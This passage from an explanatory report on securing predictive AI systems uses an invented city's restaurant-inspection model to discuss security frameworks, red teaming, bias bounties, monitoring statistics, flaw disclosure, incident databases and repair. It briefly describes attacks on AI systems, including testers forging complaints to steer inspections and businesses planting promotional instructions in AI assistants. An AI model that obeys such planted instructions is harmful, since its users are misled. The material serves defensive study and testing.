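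The paper attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard against it that few successful attacks reach the databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if prompt injection did less damage than practitioners fear, or if victims didn't report it to databases designed for software flaws. We can't tell from the incidents which explanation is right. And if we treat a high count as evidence of serious risk and a low count as evidence that the defences work, no count could lower prompt injection's ranking.

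A study of adoption would face a similar problem, because a framework that improves monitoring also increases the number of recorded incidents. Suppose that 30 owners a year in the invented city buy reviews and the city notices three. After it adopts a framework, 20 owners buy reviews and the city notices ten. Recorded cases have more than tripled even though manipulation has fallen by a third. A researcher would need a measure that doesn't depend on how closely the city monitors, such as the share of serious violations found on the rota visits among restaurants with low scores.

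For now, the reasons to adopt a framework are that it reminds people of things they might forget and gives them something to show an auditor. These benefits are worth having, but they don't justify claiming that a certified system is safe from manipulation.

### How far security should extend

Standards bodies could close the gaps in the table by extending security frameworks to social effects, or organisations could rely on impact assessors, product safety regulators and the courts that apply discrimination law to address those effects.

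Impact assessments usually cover what happens when a system works as intended or fails by accident. Security frameworks should extend beyond the model partly because these assessments can miss deliberate manipulation, such as a campaign of false complaints against one group's restaurants, whose organizers will change their method when the city responds. Product safety law is better suited to a machine that injures its operator than to a list that sends an inspector to the wrong kitchen. Discrimination law generally depends on someone bringing a case, and an owner who never learns why the restaurant's score rose has no reason to bring one. The security staff hold the records that could reveal the pattern, but they may never check them if their framework covers only the model.

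However, security engineers have no special competence to decide whether giving tourists' reviews less weight is fair. A requirement to prevent all social harm would be impossible to test, whereas prEN 18282 is intended to provide objective criteria. A wide remit can also be dangerous, because a department responsible for "security" against harmful speech may start treating angry but honest complaints as attacks.

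The instruction to NIST adds a political objection, because a government can have whole subjects removed from a voluntary framework without the legislative vote needed to repeal a discrimination law. Legal duties can also be delayed, as when the EU's amendment postponed those for stand-alone systems by 16 months. Before it passed, Agent Liability EU noted that the fundamental rights impact assessments required of some users of high-risk AI would move with them to December 2027. An organisation that relied entirely on those assessments to cover social effects could wait another year before anyone examined those effects.

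It is better to widen what security staff investigate but not what they decide. They should find out who is hurt when a manipulation succeeds and who is hurt by each defence, then pass the results to someone with the authority to act. Suppose that Asian restaurants make up a tenth of the invented city's restaurants but 12 of the 20 that rivals falsely accused. A security clerk can establish that pattern and check whether a few callers were responsible. The city's lawyers can then judge whether acting on such complaints breaks discrimination law, and officials can decide whether to keep using the complaints.

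### A choice for the invented city

ETSI's baseline would make a sensible main checklist for the city because it is free and specific, and it covers an organisation that both builds and runs its model. The city could use the realized techniques in ATLAS to check its threat model, and OWASP's list for the language model that reads reviews. It doesn't need to buy ISO/IEC 27090 unless a supplier or an insurer wants it. A bank in the EU would instead start from Article 15 and the draft standard, because it will eventually have to satisfy a regulator.

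The city should then add a page listing the measures it found necessary in its own analysis that aren't in the baseline, such as second inspections and sending corrections to offices that copied a score. The page should also give owners, diners and cooks a way to dispute or report a wrong result without proving that there was a security incident. An assessor who checks the city against ETSI's baseline won't look at this page, so the officials need to assign someone else to check it.

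## Testing, monitoring, reporting and repair

An assessor can confirm that the invented city has a written procedure for disputed complaints, but someone has to submit a forged complaint to find out whether a clerk would notice it on a busy day.

### Testing more than the model

Red teaming began as a military exercise in questioning one's own plans. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI developers have narrowed it to a search for faults in individual models. They want teams with mixed skills to test the entire system throughout its development, including how the model, its users and their surroundings affect one another. They draw on systems theory and experience in cybersecurity, and don't count the faults that each kind of test finds. But Evtimov and colleagues' work with Microsoft supports their view, since the weaknesses there were often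 in the code between models.

In the invented city, officials could give testers a goal and a budget and let them choose the method. One tester gets a week and $100 to put a clean restaurant on the inspectors' list, and another gets the same to keep a dirty one off it. They work on a copy of the system, so the tests don't misdirect inspectors. The testers might telephone a clerk, learn which details make a complaint sound urgent, and have three friends call back with those details. An engineer who tested only the model, by typing in reviews and checking the score, would miss this attack.

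The test should continue after the score has changed. A tester can play an owner who disputes a complaint, time the clerk's reply, and check whether the correction reaches the licensing office. To test retraining, an engineer can add 20 false passes to a copy of the training table and ask a colleague to find and remove them. If that takes three weeks, officials know before launch that they may need another way to choose which restaurants to inspect during a repair of that length.

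The people who built the system will mostly test for attacks they have already thought of, so the city should also pay a cook, a restaurant owner and perhaps someone who used to sell fake reviews to test it. The testers should report to the city's auditor, because the head of inspections has a reason to prefer good results. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming for generative AI, quotes a tester who said of an employer, "They want the blue team to win", meaning the defenders. Leaders later hinted that the testers' approach was unsustainable. The study also found that organisations with regulatory duties often test only for the minimum that the authorities require, for example by checking for words on a list of sensitive terms, which would not catch a forged complaint about rats.

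### Inviting friendly manipulators

Goerzen proposed inviting "white hat trolls", people who already know how to manipulate public systems, and boyd endorsed the idea in the 2017 keynote. In *Beyond the Lulz*, a conference session held with a colleague from Data & Society, Goerzen later discussed how these trolls might audit platforms or propose controls.

The proposal follows the example of computer hackers. Goerzen and Coleman recount that in the 1990s, software companies often dismissed the flaws hackers reported to them as "theoretical". Some hackers responded by publishing the flaws. The Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, a program that let people control Windows computers remotely, with or without the owner's consent. By the early 2000s, Microsoft was recruiting hackers, and companies and hackers had agreed on ways to report flaws privately before publishing them.

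A hacker can demonstrate a software flaw on a private computer, but a troll who manipulates a live public system misleads real people. Twenty false reviews posted on the real site as a test might lead diners to choose a dirty restaurant. The invited trolls should therefore work on the city's copy, with written permission that protects them from prosecution. They will still miss some attacks that depend on the real site's filters.

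### Bounties for algorithmic harm

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a flaw. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies and campaigns against harm from AI, investigated whether bounties could also uncover harmful behaviour in algorithms. For its January 2022 report, Josh Kenway, Camille François and three colleagues reviewed the literature, examined past and present bounty programmes, and interviewed people who run such programmes, including leaders of the platform HackerOne and researchers behind the US Defense Department's "Hack the Pentagon".

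In their talk *Neither Band-Aids nor Silver Bullets*, François and Costanza-Chock (2022) reported that a few companies had already extended bug bounties beyond security. Rockstar Games, for example, accepted reports of systematic errors in the software that flags cheating players. But no clear best practice had emerged. They also warned that a company needs a "digestive system", meaning staff and procedures to assess reports and act on them, or the reports will pile up.

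The study also found that a few platforms dominate the market, their contributors aren't very diverse, and many searchers earn little or nothing. It recommends fair pay, resources for a research community that includes people from outside computer science, and active recruitment of community advocates. It also criticises the usual arrangement, which lets companies keep submitted reports secret. AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) summarises the study's recommendation on this point as a guarantee of "some form of public disclosure". The study is a good guide to how such programmes work, but it doesn't measure how much harm they prevent.

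In August 2021, Twitter offered a bounty for finding bias in the model that cropped pictures. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the winning entry showed that the model tended to favour faces that were slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it rarely selected people with white hair in group photographs and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. One found that users could avoid the crop by adding a border. Twitter found it hard to write a scoring system to compare such different harms, and it gave credit for explaining why a problem mattered as well as for code.

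AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment, in which five winners shared $7,000, but objected that the cropping model was relatively unimportant and that anyone could already test it by posting pictures. A bounty on the model that ordered people's timelines would have revealed more, but it would also have been riskier for the company.

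In the invented city, twenty fake reviews cost $100, so a $500 bounty would pay a seller as much as selling a hundred. That might persuade a small seller to explain how the trade works, but it won't persuade an owner who would lose $8,000 by failing an inspection. The city should pay only for demonstrations on its copy, because otherwise someone could damage the real data and claim a reward for finding the damage.

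### What to watch after launch

Once the system is running, the city can watch for sudden agreement among sources. Suppose it receives 10,000 complaints a year, an average of two per restaurant. If they arrived independently and were spread evenly, the expected number of times in a year that any restaurant would receive three in one week is approximately

$$5{,}000\times52\times\frac{(2/52)^3}{6}\approx2.5$$

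The rivals who made three complaints about each of 20 clean restaurants would produce 20 such cases in a single week. But honest complaints also come in clusters. One bad batch of oysters can make six diners ill on the same evening, and popular restaurants receive more complaints anyway. A clerk should therefore look into a burst of complaints quickly, but the software shouldn't discard them.

Shifts in the inputs are another warning sign. In the invented city, 200 of the 1,000 monthly reviews normally come from new accounts. Chance might move that number by about 25, but a rise to 300 needs an explanation. Owners may be buying reviews, a festival may have brought tourists, or the review site may have changed its filter. The clerk should ask the site before accusing anyone.

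Neither measure shows what is happening in the kitchens. To find out, the city needs outcomes from restaurants that the model didn't select. The 20 weekly rota visits can supply them if officials shuffle the rota first; otherwise, one week's visits might all fall in the same district. Even with shuffling, owners could work out that a restaurant just visited won't come up again on the rota for years. Drawing 20 names afresh each week would prevent that, but the city could no longer guarantee reaching every restaurant within 250 weeks.

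The random sample is also slow to reveal small changes. In three months, inspectors make 260 rota visits. If they find serious violations in 10 percent of them, the true rate for the city could plausibly be from 6 to 14 percent. After a year, with 1,040 visits, the range narrows to about 8 to 12 percent. The city would soon notice if that rate doubled, but it might need years to confirm a rise from 10 to 12 percent.

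### Why most flags fall on honest people

Suppose that 50 of the invented city's 10,000 complaints are forged. The city buys a detector that catches 99 percent of forgeries and wrongly flags only 2 percent of honest complaints. It flags about 50 forged complaints and 199 of the 9,950 honest ones. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.99\times50}{0.99\times50+0.02\times9{,}950}=\frac{49.5}{248.5}\approx0.20$$

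Four in five flags fall on honest people, even though the seller can truthfully advertise that the detector catches 99 percent of forgeries. Catching the last 1 percent would hardly change this, because the 199 false flags would remain. For nine in ten flags to be right, the share of honest people the detector flags would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.055 percent.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common forgery is. If a campaign raised the number of forged complaints to 500 in the same 10,000, the detector would flag 495 forged complaints and 190 honest ones, so 72 percent of its flags would be correct. The city can't know in advance how common forgery will be in a given year, so it shouldn't let the detector reject complaints by itself.

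A clerk could instead review the flagged complaints, about five a week. If the clerk recognises 80 percent of the flagged forgeries and clears 90 percent of the flagged honest complaints, the city rejects about 40 forged complaints and 20 honest ones. That is much better than rejecting 199 honest ones, but a third of the rejected callers have told the truth. Rejected callers therefore need a way to appeal to somebody other than the first clerk.

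This is harder with the cook who reports rats anonymously, because the city has no address to write to. It could give every caller a reference number, which they could use to ask what happened, add evidence or appeal without leaving a name. If a flagged complaint describes an immediate danger, the city should send an inspector anyway. A wasted visit uses one of the week's 100 inspections, but ignoring a true report could make people ill.

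### Reporting a flaw in a model

In ordinary vulnerability disclosure, a researcher privately tells a company about a fault in its software, allows time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, explain why this process works poorly for machine learning models. Everyone expects a spam filter to make some mistakes, so a report of one missed message is of little use to the company, but a repeatable method of getting past the filter is worth reporting. If a report contains several bad examples, somebody has to decide whether they reveal a pattern or the reporter picked them selectively.

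Their alternative starts with a public document in which the vendor states what the model is for, how well it should perform, and which faults the vendor doesn't intend to fix. Any unexpected behaviour outside those aims and limits then counts as a flaw.

| Question | Ordinary vulnerability disclosure | Coordinated Flaw Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What can someone report? | A weakness that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability | Behaviour that breaks the vendor's own statement, including bias |
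| What evidence does it take? | Steps that reproduce the fault | Sample inputs with the outputs that the model shouldn't give |
| Who settles a dispute? | Mostly the vendor, though some programmes offer mediation | An independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data |
| What happens after a repair? | Users install the corrected version | The vendor keeps the samples and tests later models on them |

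In the invented city, an owner whose clean restaurant scores 72 has found a mistake that an appeal can correct. Another owner might show that the system itself is flawed because any three callers can put almost any restaurant on the list. If officials replied that this owner's ten examples were unusual, the panel could check the city's full records, which the owner isn't allowed to see.

The weak point is that the vendor writes the statement, so a company that promises very little has few reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues propose that an unplanned use should count as within a model's scope once many people use the model that way. The whole process was still a proposal in 2024, with a trial to follow.

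AI companies' existing reporting channels have large gaps. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36 percent had no way to report a vulnerability and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Where policies addressed particular flaws, 90 percent accepted reports of model extraction, but only 45 percent accepted reports of harmful output and 17 percent accepted reports of false statements made up by a model. Most public incidents concern the content that models produce, which is the kind of problem companies least often accept reports about.

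People who find a channel for reporting a flaw may still need to use several. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. A person who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each company. After consulting 49 experts, Longpre and colleagues built a system that sends one report to several developers, coordinators and databases, with only six required fields. People reporting flaws had asked for a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on, so the system shows further questions only where earlier answers make them relevant.

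### When there is no clean patch

A programmer can often repair ordinary software by correcting a few lines. A model's behaviour depends on many weights together, so retraining it to fix one fault may make it worse at something else. The Georgetown University research centre CSET warns in *Securing AI* that repairs to models often fix a vulnerability only partly and involve considerable trade-offs. Gmail's file identifier is an exception at least on trade-offs, since scrambling the files with a secret key involved almost none.

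CSET therefore wants reports to emphasise ways of limiting the damage and to reach users as well as vendors, because users may have to protect themselves. In the invented city, that could mean capping how much reviews can change a score while engineers look for a better model. CSET also says attacks on machine learning are brittle and less disruptive outside the laboratory. That is less true of AI assistants now. Microsoft has found ordinary businesses planting promotional instructions in them.

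Publishing an unrepaired flaw can help the next manipulator, but hiding it leaves honest people unable to protect themselves. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw on Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a military code should remain safe even if the enemy learns how it works. They concede that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder. But relying on secrecy is dangerous, because the flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and outsiders who could help repair it never see it. They note that security researchers generally favour disclosing flaws in stages, starting with the developer.

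Kerckhoffs's principle works for codes because the secret part, the key, is small and easy to replace. A predictive system often has no such key. Once owners know which words in a review lower a score, the city can't easily find new words that predict clean kitchens equally well. It can still apply the principle to parts of the system. Officials can publish the cap on favourable reviews, which works even if every owner knows about it. They can keep the order of the rota secret and reshuffle it if it leaks. They should tell the panel and the testers which words lower a score, and publish those words once the cap or a new model has made knowing them nearly useless. If no remedy is ready after 90 days, officials should at least tell the people at risk that the score is unreliable and how to challenge it.

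### What the incident databases hold

Public databases collect cases in which AI systems have caused harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and human editors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news reports. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged these two databases with a third and counted 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The companies that provided or used the systems had reported fewer than 2 percent of these incidents.

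A rising total doesn't show that AI has become more harmful, because the number also depends on how much people use the systems and what share of the harm reaches the database. If use doubled, harm per use fell by a quarter and twice the share of cases reached the news, the recorded total would triple:

$$2\times0.75\times2=3$$

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a case must pass to enter an AI incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the case and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If half of all cases passed each stage, fewer than 2 percent would get through. Harms from manipulated predictions probably get through less often. A diner who gets food poisoning because a restaurant owner bought reviews has no reason to suspect that a model was involved.

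The cases that do get recorded tend to be dramatic, recent and reported in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone can report. All of its accounts came from journalists, regulators or other third parties rather than from the children themselves.

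The records can also distort what they include. In the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated summary attributes the attacks to "over 50 companies", but Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies. The OECD's monitor also groups articles within four-day windows, so it may count a case twice if the case returns to the news months later. In the AI Incident Database, one entry may cover many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025 that together represented about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations.

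Researchers can correct for some distortions in incident data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that adjusts for reporting delays and uses Google search trends to account for changes in public attention. These adjustments can't account for types of harm that nobody reports.

Company filings also give an incomplete record of these risks. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to things like public information and democratic processes. Companies owe investors information about risks to the company, and these harms mostly fall on other people.

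Mandatory reports could be more complete, but the public may not see them. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the authorities, who have no duty to publish the reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis as well as notice of the incident. The public databases can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is, but an organisation choosing what to test can still learn a lot from them, because even one good record proves that an attack is possible.

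### Repairing the system and its past decisions

No published case seems to follow a manipulated predictive system from the discovery of the manipulation to the correction of past decisions. Twitter's cropping model is a partial example, though it was biased rather than manipulated. Users complained in October 2020, and Twitter's own tests confirmed that the model didn't treat everyone equally. In May 2021, the company began showing standard photographs uncropped on phones instead of replacing the model with a fairer one. It later published what the bounty found, partly to warn others who had trained models on the same public data about where people look in pictures. Twitter limited the harm and told the public, but a badly cropped photograph needs much less correction than a wrongly refused loan.

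Suppose the invented city discovers that an inspector has taken bribes for a year. The inspector recorded 260 results, 200 of them passes. To contain the damage, officials should first suspend the inspector and stop using the current model to choose which restaurants to inspect. They can restore a copy of the model's weights from before the bribes began, or schedule inspections by rota, which finds fewer violations per visit but doesn't depend on the false results. If they already know some kitchens are dangerous, they should warn diners at once.

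Next, they restore trusted data. A clerk uses the provenance records to find the inspector's rows and removes them from the training table, but keeps a copy for investigators. The city now knows less about those kitchens, so other inspectors visit the 200 that passed. That takes two weeks if they make no other visits, or ten weeks at 20 visits a week. They should also check the 60 that failed, because an inspector who sells passes may also have failed owners who refused to pay.

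Once the clerk has removed the false rows, the engineer can retrain the model. Otherwise, the new model would learn the same mistakes. Before putting it into use, the engineer tests it on the samples from old flaw reports, as Cattell and colleagues recommend, because a flaw that disappeared from one version can return in another.

The repaired model will improve future inspection lists, but the city still has to revisit the decisions it made with the old one. The engineer runs the new model on the complaints and reviews that the city had in each of the past 52 weeks and compares the results with the lists the inspectors used. If 150 restaurants should have been on a list but never were, and inspectors have since visited 40 of them for other reasons, the other 110 go to the top of the next lists. If the licensing office refused a permit because of a wrong score, the city should ask it to decide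 again without waiting for the owner to appeal, because the owner may never have known that the score played a part.

Finally, the city tells the people affected. Each owner gets a letter that explains which decision was wrong, what the city has changed and how to dispute the new result. The city doesn't know who the diners are, so it can't write to them, but it can publish the names of the restaurants that failed their second inspection, with the dates of the false passes, so that someone who fell ill after eating there can find out why the kitchen was still open.
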